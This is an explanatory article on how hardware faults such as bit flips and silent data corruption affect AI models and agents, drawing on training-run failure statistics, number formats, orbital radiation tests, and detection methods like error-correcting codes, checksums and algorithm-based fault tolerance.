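# Robustness of AI Agents to Hardware Faults and Corrupted Self-Knowledge

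## What hardware faults and corrupted self-knowledge are

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations, forms beliefs from them and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. It runs on chips, which sometimes fail. A circuit may have a manufacturing flaw, a transistor may wear out, or a particle from space may turn a stored 0 into a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. Most of these faults are harmless. A few change a result without being detected, and the agent carries on with a wrong value in its memory, its reasoning or its goal.

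An agent may also keep a record of what program it runs, what it is trying to achieve, and how reliable it has been. This record is its self-knowledge, and it is usually stored on the same chips as the rest of the agent. When a fault makes the record false, the agent can be wrong about whether it is working properly. The subject draws on hardware engineering for how such faults arise and how machines survive them, and on epistemology and decision theory for how anyone should think and act when they have evidence that their own thinking has gone wrong.

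### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, largely following *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). For hardware, the fault is the physical defect or disturbance, the error is the wrong internal state it causes, and the failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. For example, if an agent runs the refrigeration in a vaccine store, a particle might strike a memory chip (the fault) and change the stored temperature of one room (the error), causing the agent to shut off the cooling there (the failure).

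This chain often stops partway. A fault can lie dormant until some input exercises the bad circuit. An error can vanish because the program overwrites the value before using it or, as *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) points out, multiplies it by zero. The chain can also continue into a larger system, since the failure of a part is a fault in the system that contains it. A memory chip that returns a wrong word has failed, but the agent reading that word may still behave correctly.

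According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping language-model training running through hardware problems, an error that reaches the software may have no effect, silently corrupt data, or crash or hang the program. Operators notice a crash and can restart the machine. With silent data corruption, the hardware delivers a wrong result without any error signal, so operators don't know they need to respond.

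Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault passes without damaging the hardware. A permanent fault, such as a manufacturing defect or wear, stays until someone replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes errors that recur under particular temperatures, workloads or power fluctuations. But *LLM-PRISM* (2026) treats intermittent faults as one way a permanent fault can appear, which is probably true of many of them. Vavelidou and colleagues found that on defective servers, the same instruction could return different results when given the same inputs twice in one running program.

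### How a particle flips a bit

A memory cell holds a bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* describes how a particle can flip that bit. A fast charged particle crossing the silicon frees electrons along its track and leaves behind positively charged gaps, called holes. The electric field inside the transistor pulls the electrons and holes apart, and the circuit collects some of the charge as a brief pulse of current. If the collected charge exceeds a threshold called the critical charge, the cell switches to its opposite state, which engineers call a single-event upset. The cell is undamaged and will store the next value correctly.

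Many of the particles begin as cosmic rays, which strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. At ground level, neutrons matter most. A neutron has no charge, so it cannot free electrons directly, but it can hit a silicon nucleus and produce charged fragments that do. Chip packaging is another source, because traces of uranium and thorium in it emit alpha particles. In 1978 two Intel researchers traced random memory errors to the ceramic lids on the company's chips. The lid supplier's plant used water contaminated by uranium mine waste upstream.

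According to Chatterjee (2020) in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, a particle strike can have no observable effect, cause a passing disturbance, change a logic state or permanently damage the chip.

An upset also leaves little to inspect afterwards, so engineers diagnose it by ruling out other causes. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude, and 15 passengers went to hospital. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation for corrupting flight-control data and temporarily grounded about 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a return to an earlier software version. According to Astronomy's *Our planet's electronic vulnerability* (2026), researchers at the University of Surrey questioned this explanation because radiation levels were normal that day. The cause may have been a particle from outside the solar system, but nobody can be certain that a particle was involved.

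### What error-correcting codes can repair

The standard protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect or repair some flipped ones. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) was motivated by failures in two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Together, the two machines had two or three relay failures a day early on. They could detect these failures, but detection often halted the computation, and nobody was there to restart it on nights and weekends.

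The simplest check is a parity bit, which the machine sets so that the total number of 1s is even. One flip makes the total odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Hamming's seven-bit code finds the position with three such checks, on overlapping groups:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 3 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Suppose the stored word is 0111100 and the fifth bit flips, leaving 0111000. Checks 1 and 3 now fail, and check 2 passes. Writing 1 for a failed check and 0 for a passed one, from check 3 down to check 1, gives 101, which is 5 in binary, so the hardware flips the fifth bit back.

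This code cannot correct two flips. If bits 5 and 6 both change, the checks point to position 3, and the attempted repair introduces a third error there. Hamming added an eighth bit that holds a parity check over the whole word. A single flip changes the overall parity and a double flip does not, so the hardware can repair a single flip and at least report a double one. Memory today commonly uses a larger version with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, as Rauch describes. Three flips in one word can still look like a single flip and lead to a wrong repair. Since one particle can upset several neighbouring cells, designers place the bits of a word some distance apart.

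A bigger gap is that these codes protect stored data but not computation. If a multiplier circuit produces a wrong product, the memory computes check bits for that product and every later check passes. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of such errors in language-model training, adds that a transient arithmetic error leaves no persistent state, which makes it harder to catch than a storage failure.

### One number, several flips

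How much a flip matters depends heavily on which bit it hits. Neural networks store what they have learned as a very large set of numbers, their weights, and one common format gives each number 32 bits: one for the sign $s$, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $f$. For ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^s \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right) \times 2^{\,e-127}.$$

The number 0.5 has $s = 0$, $f = 0$ and $e = 126$. Single flips then give the following.

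| Bit that flips | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row the exponent field jumps from 126 to 254, so the value becomes $2^{127}$. The physical event is the same in every row. A change of 0.00000006 will almost always disappear in the noise of the network's arithmetic. A weight of 10³⁸ can swamp every sum it enters, but a simple check on the size of numbers would catch it. The sign flip is harder to detect, because −0.5 is an ordinary weight and would pass that check. MLSysBook's textbook chapter *Robust AI* uses this case as an example. In an image classifier, the flip reverses the sign of a feature that the network computes, and the error spreads through the later layers.

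### What a fault can damage in an agent

Classical models of rational choice exclude such events. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the agent in these models to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game through a controller but whose mind is outside it. A real agent is inside the world it acts on and is made of the same kind of parts, so faults that can affect a memory chip can also affect the agent's thinking.

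Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a decision procedure as rules that take beliefs and goals and select an action. Each of those elements is open to damage, and so is the agent's record of itself. In the vaccine store the damage would look like this:

- **Stored facts.** The temperature of room four changes from 5 °C to some other value. The agent reasons correctly from a false premise, and another look at the thermometer would put it right.
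- **The reasoning process.** The facts and the goal are intact, but a comparison comes out the wrong way round and the conclusion does not follow.
- **The goal.** The target temperature is 5 °C, and a flipped sign bit makes it −5 °C. The agent now freezes the vaccines with full competence, and whenever it checks its plan against its goal, the plan passes.
- **The record of itself.** The agent keeps a count of recent memory errors. A count of 4,096 is a single bit away from zero.

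In a language-model agent, the same weights encode facts, habits of reasoning and whatever works as a goal, so one bit flip may affect several of these at once.

An agent would look in its self-record to find out about damage, so errors there are harder to detect than errors in other data. A sound agent can use its other faculties to discover that a stored temperature is wrong, but if the error count is wrong, the fault is in the record that should report faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that any detecting mechanism can fail in two ways, by signalling a loss of function that has not occurred or by missing one that has. The agent cannot tell from the entry alone whether either has happened. It can run a second check, but that check also depends on hardware, quite possibly the same hardware.

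An agent's self-knowledge can also become false without being corrupted itself. If a bit flip changes the target temperature while a separate description of the agent's purpose still reads 5 °C, the description is now false because the agent has changed. The mismatch is at least a clue to the fault, provided that the agent compares the two and the comparison works.

Ordinary uncertainty about the world is less serious than doubt about one's own reasoning. An agent that does not know whether a delivery will arrive can gather evidence and rely on its reasoning to weigh it, but an agent that doubts its reasoning has to weigh the evidence with the same reasoning it doubts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit at the wrong moment. Someone who worries about that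 is doubting the device, which is different from being unsure about tomorrow's weather. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence.

With a software bug, the machine correctly carries out a wrong program, so a second machine given the same program and inputs will usually make the same mistake. With a hardware fault, the machine fails to carry out a program that may be correct. If the cause was a particle strike, a second machine will usually give a different answer and so expose the error. But some bugs depend on such intricate conditions that they look like transient faults, and a design flaw in a chip affects most or all chips of its batch, so two of them may agree on a wrong answer. Hardware faults can also be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of an attacker who heats memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that break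 the software's security.

### Expected value and three decision theories

An agent that suspects it is damaged must still decide how to act, and the usual starting point is expected value. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as a weighted average, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, restarting loses 10 units of work, while carrying on loses nothing if the agent is sound and 500 units if it is damaged. At a 1% chance of damage, carrying on has an expected loss of 5 units and is the better choice. At 3%, the expected loss is 15 units, and the agent should restart.

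That calculation takes the chance of damage as given. It becomes difficult when the action itself bears on that chance, and three theories handle this case differently.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking it, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, where $a$ is the action, $o$ an outcome and $U(o)$ the outcome's value. This expected value reflects everything the action is evidence for, including things it does not cause.

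Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as requiring outcomes to depend on the act causally and not merely evidentially. The agent imagines intervening in a causal model of the world to set the action, so the action is no longer evidence about its causes.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone predicting it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes this as an intervention in a model with both logical and causal connections.

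EDT and CDT lead to different choices in an old thought experiment where a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT the agent smokes, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. Under EDT, at least in its simple form, the agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT gives the same answer as CDT here, because the lesion does not run the agent's decision procedure. It gives the same answer as EDT when two exact psychological twins must each choose whether to cooperate. Both cooperate because each will reach the same conclusion as the other, while under CDT both defect and end up worse off.

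A flipped bit is like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem because it can be a hidden physical cause of both odd behaviour and harm. The cosmic ray problem, in which an agent treats its own unusual action as a sign of malfunction, builds on this similarity. Faults also matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twins' choices match only as long as both carry out the procedure correctly.

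An agent running on fallible hardware raises three questions. What should it believe about its own condition when it must interpret all its evidence with reasoning that may be faulty? Given that belief, should it carry on, ask for help, or stop? And what should engineers build around it so that safety does not depend on the agent answering the first two questions correctly?

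## How often AI hardware goes wrong and what it does to a model

An agent that suspects it is damaged needs a starting estimate of how likely that is. The estimate depends on how often hardware returns wrong results and how often those results change what a model does. Companies with large fleets of machines have measured how often hardware returns wrong results fairly well, but the effect on models is harder to measure because most wrong results have no visible effect.

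### Silently faulty processors

The first fleet-wide figures came from Google and Facebook (now Meta) in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores at Google, which had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes computed wrong answers. Google found a few of them per several thousand machines but kept the exact rate confidential.

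A harmless change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more heavily, and the engineers noticed the problem when a small group of machines began to return wrong results. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary on the Google and Facebook papers, quotes several of the cases. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and a matching mistake when decrypting it. The data decrypted correctly on that core but came out as gibberish on any other, so a check run on the same core would have passed.

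Facebook's paper *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* describes one case in which a program that decompressed files kept losing some of them. One core of one machine computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core computed 1.1⁵² correctly, and the machine's logs recorded no error. By the time it published the paper, Facebook had found silent corruption on hundreds of processors.

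*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) reports silent data corruption in about one in a thousand of Meta's devices, against the one in a million that earlier studies assumed for errors from cosmic rays. In an engineering post, Meta (2025) repeats both numbers and links the higher one to the growing density of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. But that figure comes from the 2021 study of ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about accelerators. It is also a share of devices with no time period, so it doesn't show how often a given device makes errors. It does suggest that at ground level, defects and wear cause far more silent errors than cosmic rays do.

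### Failures in large training runs

Failure rates are easier to measure when training a large language model, because thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common accelerators) work on one job for weeks and engineers log every stop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, records 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), GPU failures made up 30.1% and failures of the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory 17.2%.

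The run used 16,384 GPUs for a total of about 21 million GPU-hours and averaged one unexpected interruption every 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions, but the whole cluster stopped every three hours. Other clusters have failed more often for their size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours.

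*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed only six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one every nine days for the whole cluster. The paper also cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The ByteDance rate is probably a better estimate than the Llama 3 figure, which includes only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers then traced to hardware.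 Other methods found only one further case in ByteDance's jobs.

These counts depend heavily on the definition of a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports that an earlier ByteDance system logged 5,948 "implicit" failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is several hundred times the rate per GPU-hour that Lei and colleagues found, but implicit failures include any degradation without an explicit error signal, and many may be software bugs.

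Silent errors also cluster on a few bad devices. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 37 came from silent corruption or other numerical errors, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, sometimes after several days of work. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Lei and colleagues likewise found that every incident they detected came from a permanent fault that recurred on the same device.

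An agent on a randomly chosen GPU will most likely never encounter such an error, but one on a defective GPU may encounter many. After one confirmed error, the agent should therefore consider another much more likely.

An agent also can't assume that a device that was healthy at installation will stay healthy. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, a further 10% within six months and the remaining 40% after about a year. Once a GPU had begun to fail, its error rate usually rose. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The errors came from the computing circuits rather than the memory, which was protected by error-correcting codes.

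Errors on a defective GPU can be very hard to reproduce. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million replays. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity, but only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

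### What silent errors do to training

During training, a model predicts text, and the training program calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The program then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly. A wrong number at any of these steps can affect the weights.

Meta describes two ways hardware faults can disrupt training. In the first, a calculation produces "not a number" (NaN), the value computers use for results such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it spreads from one GPU to the entire cluster, and training halts. In the second, the gradient is wrong but looks ordinary. The GPUs share it as if it were correct, and training appears to progress while the weights move in a worse direction. It can take weeks or months to notice.

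To study what real faults do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had rejected for silent corruption, paired each with a healthy server, and trained identical models on both. They set up the software to produce exactly the same numbers on any two healthy servers, so any difference came from the fault. They compared intermediate results and found errors on 12 of the 15 faulty servers. On one of these, individual numbers were wrong by factors of more than a billion.

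The effect on training was mostly small. In the worst case, the gradient error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, but the faulty servers' weights slowly drifted away from the healthy server's. One faulty server computed correctly for 450 steps before its weights began to diverge.

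They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, which means they trained it further on a narrower task, in this case six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a reading-comprehension set called CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy server answered 90.8% of questions correctly, and 14 of the 15 models trained on faulty servers scored about the same. Each of those 14 models gave a different answer from the healthy server's model on at most 6.2% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of answers, so the faults usually had no more effect than reordering the data.

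The model from the remaining server scored zero. Its loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning, which left no time to recover. Models from two other servers had similar spikes earlier, but recovered as training continued.

These results probably overstate the harm from one bad server in a large run, where thousands of healthy servers would dilute its errors. But taking the measurements slowed the chips, which may have made errors rarer than in normal use.

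Loss spikes also occur in production runs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs started from the same saved state on one ByteDance cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, and was normal in the other four. A software bug would usually have caused a spike at the same step each time.

Two experiments with artificial faults are consistent with this. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner injected faults into LLaMA models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, and saw NaNs, brief spikes in the loss and lasting changes to the weights. In *TrainSDC*, training of Llama and Qwen models diverged when the experimenters corrupted 100,000 numbers without protection. With protection, training converged, and perplexity rose by about 0.17. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word,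 and a perplexity of 20 roughly corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Corrupted training matters for an agent's self-knowledge because the damage outlasts the hardware fault. Once the corrupted weights are copied to healthy chips, a hardware test will not detect the damage.

### One flipped bit through a transformer

Faults can also occur after training, when the model is in use. Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. It passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's list. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token,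 picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

If a bit flips in a stored weight, the model uses the wrong weight for every token in every conversation on that machine until someone reloads the model. Meta notes that such persistent errors can affect thousands of users and bypass rules meant to protect privacy or data integrity.

A flip in an activation, one of the numbers a model computes while processing a token, can affect later tokens. The model discards most activations once it has processed the token. But in every layer it stores two lists of numbers per token, known as the key-value cache, so that the attention step doesn't have to recompute them. If the wrong activation feeds into one of these lists, the error can affect every later token until the conversation ends or the model rebuilds the cache.

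If a bit flip lowers the correct token's probability from 93% to 92%, a model that always picks the most likely token will still pick that one. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one is picked. A wrong token then becomes part of the text, and the model processes it at every later step as its own output.

In an agent, that text may include a tool call, a command that other software carries out. In the vaccine store, a flipped bit might cause the agent to write −5 °C instead of 5 °C when it sets the temperature of room four. By the time the refrigeration system receives the command, the flipped bit may already be gone. The agent's log contains a properly formatted command to cool the room to −5 °C, and when the agent plans its next step, it may treat this as a decision it made for a good reason. No hardware check can help at that point, because the stored bits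 correctly represent the wrong text, but checking the thermometer again could reveal the error.

An agent also has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a single question. If each step has a probability $p$ of a harmful error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$, or roughly $np$ when $np$ is small. The formula leaves out recovery, but an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes undo it.

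### Why most flips disappear and a few are ruinous

Transformers add up many numbers at a time, so a small error in one has little effect on the total. A typical sum might have 4,096 terms. If the terms have random signs and magnitudes of about 1, the magnitude of the total will usually be around 64, the square root of 4,096. A bit flip that doubles one term changes the total by about 1, or less than 2%. The next layer combines this total with thousands of others, most of which are correct.

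A very large error has the opposite effect. Before each step, a transformer rescales a token's list of numbers so that a typical entry has a size of about 1. Suppose a flipped bit turns one of 4,096 entries into a million. The rescaling divides everything by about 15,600, so the bad entry becomes 64 and all the others shrink to about 0.00006. That step loses almost all the information the model had computed about the token.

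The number format limits how large the error can get. The table shows the effect of flipping the most damaging bit of the number 0.5 in four formats used for AI models. That bit is the top exponent bit in the first three formats and the sign bit in INT8, which stores whole-number multiples of a fixed step.

| Format | Total bits | 0.5 after the worst single flip |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
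| FP16 | 16 | 32,768 |
| FP8 (4 exponent bits) | 8 | 128 |
| INT8 (in steps of 1/128) | 8 | −0.5 |

Measurements on a simulated chip agree with this. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) reports the effects of 100,000 faults injected into an open-source processor as it multiplied matrices. Flips in exponent bits caused much larger errors than flips elsewhere, and FP8 had at most a tenth as many silent errors as the wider formats. Meta, however, argues that compact formats make silent corruption in training worse because each bit carries more information. Both could be right, because a narrow range limits how large an error a flip can cause, but an eight-bit number also has fewer unimportant bits. The simulation measured errors in matrix products and did not test whether a model's answers changed.

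Some bits remain dangerous even in a narrow format such as INT8. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tests OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, in that format. In each of 500 runs, the experimenters flipped a random 0.03% of the bits in the weights of its main layers, which is around 200,000 flips across about 85 million weights. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, which the experimenters counted as catastrophic failure. They then replayed individual flips from some of the failed runs and found some that could ruin the model on their own.

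If a single bit caused each of the 26 failures, roughly one flip in four million ruined the model. This rough estimate comes from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. Still, it suggests that a single random flip in a stored weight is very unlikely to ruin a model, though it can ruin one completely.

Location within a layer seems to matter too. Ma and colleagues saw errors in the forward computation (the part that also runs when a model is in use) on nine faulty servers. On all nine, errors were more common in attention than in the feed-forward step, by a factor of about 5 to more than 100. Zheng and colleagues found that the GPU units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than those for matrix multiplication. This might partly explain the difference, since attention uses exponentials, but the two studies covered different hardware.

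The bigger doubt about fault-injection experiments is that real faults may not look like random bit flips. Signals that arrive late in a circuit tend to corrupt the higher bits of a number, so *ReaLM* (2025) injects errors there. The faulty GPU that returned infinity or a reversed sign also made much larger errors than a typical random flip would. Experiments that flip every bit with equal probability may therefore underestimate the harm from defective circuits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) works closer to the hardware, flipping bits in a GPU's registers as it executes instructions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injects several fault patterns at different stages of generating text.

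Accidental faults are still a much milder threat than sabotage, because deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than random ones.

The losses reported above all come from models that predicted text or answered questions, not from agents carrying out tasks over several steps. They therefore don't show how often a flip leads to a wrong action, or how often an agent would catch it in time.

### AI chips in orbit

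Particle strikes cause a small share of hardware faults on the ground, but a larger share in orbit, where there is little atmosphere to stop them. Google's Project Suncatcher is a research effort to run AI on solar-powered satellites. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested the project's chip, Google's Trillium TPU AI accelerator. They placed a TPU and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, computing tests and a transformer.

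Besides flipping bits, radiation degrades a chip's electronics as the total dose builds up, but this damage looks manageable over a five-year mission. The team expects a shielded chip in low Earth orbit to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over the five years. The high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. The chips kept passing the other tests up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any chip received.

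Bit flips are more of a concern. Silent corruption occurred about once every 17 rad while the chip ran typical transformer workloads, mostly because radiation struck its logic circuits and on-chip memory. At the expected dose, this is about nine events per chip per year. About once every 44 rad, or three to four times a year, the high-bandwidth memory also had an error that its error-correcting code could detect but not repair.

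The team converts the silent error rate to roughly one per 3 million inferences, assuming the chip performs one inference (one run of the model) per second, and considers this likely acceptable. An agent that needs 1,000 such inferences per task would have a silent error in about one task in 3,000. Most of these errors might not change what the agent does.

Training is a harder case because many chips contribute to the same weights. At nine events per chip per year, a cluster of 10,000 chips in orbit would have a silent error about every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

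The beam test used protons, so it didn't reproduce the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which deposit more energy along their tracks. The team also had no reliable count of the errors that the memory had repaired, because its firmware reports single-bit repairs only once they pass a threshold set by the vendor. An agent that relied on the same count to judge its own condition would also miss repairs below that threshold.

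*Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100, the type of GPU that Meta used for Llama 3, has trained a small language model, nanoGPT, in space. This shows that an ordinary data-centre chip can work there, but one successful run is little evidence of how often it makes silent mistakes. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the reliability of off-the-shelf chips in orbit as uncertain, and adds that the kinds of error depend on the chip's architecture, its memory and the number format.

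## How an agent can detect its own malfunction

Some signs of a fault depend on the agent's reasoning much more than others. Memory hardware counts the errors it repairs whether or not the agent is reasoning well. But when an agent is asked whether it is working normally, its answer comes from the same computation that may be faulty. The checks below are ordered roughly from most to least independent of the agent's reasoning.

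### Signals from the hardware

Hardware can log each time error-correcting memory repairs a flipped bit or detects a double flip that it can't repair. A rising count is good evidence that a memory chip is failing. The check bits add 12.5% to storage, and MLSysBook puts the extra memory traffic at 12–25%.

The ECC error count misses errors in computation, which ECC doesn't cover. *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space* (Wang, Myint and colleagues) reports that the caches of ordinary chips also lack error correction. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) reports that the GPU circuits that hold running totals during INT8 matrix multiplication lack it too.

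A current meter can reveal a latchup, a small short circuit that radiation sometimes causes. A latchup overheats the chip and can destroy it in about five minutes unless someone cuts the power. The extra current can be as low as 0.07 amps, while a processor's normal current may vary between 1.7 and 4.5 amps, so Wang and colleagues look for the extra current only while the processor is idle. In more than 960 hours of ground tests, their detector caught every simulated latchup, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. It added 2% to running time and can't show whether any result was wrong.

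### Checksums on weights and memory

A checksum is a short number computed from a large block of data. An operator can compute one from a model's weights while they are intact and store it on another device. Software later recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one. A strong checksum detects practically any change to the weights, including a flipped sign that leaves a plausible value.

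This check misses damage that happened before the operator computed the reference checksum, such as corruption during training. It also misses errors in activations, which have no fixed correct value to compare against. The main overhead is reading every weight. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and generating one token for one user requires reading roughly that much. Checking the weights once every thousand tokens would add about 0.1% to memory traffic, plus the work of computing the checksum.

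Software can also use the model's structure to locate harmful bit flips in the weights and restore the original values. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports high accuracy and low overhead for this approach on several language models, against both random flips and deliberate attacks.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In 1984 Huang and Abraham published a way to check a multiplication without repeating it, which they called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take this example:

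$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two rows of $A$ gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by $B$ gives (62, 72). These must equal the column sums of the product, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. In the same way, adding the two columns of $B$ gives (11, 15), and multiplying $A$ by that gives (41, 93), the row sums of the product.

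If a bit flips and 22 becomes 30, the top row adds up to 49 instead of 41, and the right column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry must be where that row and column meet, and it is 8 too large, so the software can subtract 8.

Several errors can cancel out. If the hardware returned 27 and 14 in the top row and 35 and 58 in the bottom row, every entry would be wrong by 8, but all four sums would be right. Napolean and colleagues designed a more elaborate check, which detected every fault they injected on an Nvidia H100. In a medical language model using INT8, it eliminated all the silent corruption they observed but cut throughput by 30%.

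In theory, the basic method should need far less computation. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and computing the expected sums adds less than 0.05%. But *Not All Errors Are Equal* points out that the check needs extra memory reads, and memory speed already limits how fast most language models generate text. Engineers would also have to rewrite many specialised GPU programs, so the paper proposes protecting only selected layers.

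Rounding causes another problem. Computers round most non-integer results, so the sums rarely match exactly and the check needs a tolerance. In the version Ma and colleagues tested, the tolerance is

$$k\,u\,\lVert A\rVert_\infty\lVert B\rVert_\infty,$$

where $k$ is the number of terms in each sum, $u$ is the largest relative rounding error of the number format, and $\lVert A\rVert_\infty$ is the largest row sum of $A$, ignoring signs. With 32-bit numbers and 4,096 terms, $ku$ is about 0.0002. With bfloat16, $u$ is 1/256 and $ku$ is 16. No correct row sum can exceed $\lVert A\rVert_\infty\lVert B\rVert_\infty$, so the tolerance would be 16 times the largest possible correct answer. Ma and colleagues conclude that this version can't be used with bfloat16, a standard format for AI models. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) instead bases its false-alarm bound for bfloat16 on measurements.

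A very strict tolerance causes unnecessary recomputation, because many small errors don't affect the model's output. *ReaLM* adjusts its check to how well the model tolerates errors, so it recomputes less often.

Checksummed multiplication also misses errors outside matrix multiplication, including those in the exponentials in attention. In ByteDance's defective GPUs, the units for such functions failed more often than the matrix units. The check also passes if the inputs are already wrong when the software computes the checksums.

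### Repeated work, test questions and plausible values

The simplest way to check a computation is to run it twice and compare the results. This catches an error from a particle strike that affects only one run, but if both runs use the same hardware, it misses a defect that gives the same wrong answer each time, like the one that made a Facebook core compute 1.1⁵³ as 0. A second run on different hardware can catch such a defect. The software must also add numbers in the same order both times, or rounding alone can make the results differ.

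Running everything twice at least doubles the work. Spacecraft often run a program three times in a row and take a majority vote. Wang and colleagues ran the copies in parallel instead, which reduced the added running time by 63% on average. They had to prevent the copies from sharing data in the processor's cache, because one flipped bit there could give every copy the same wrong input.

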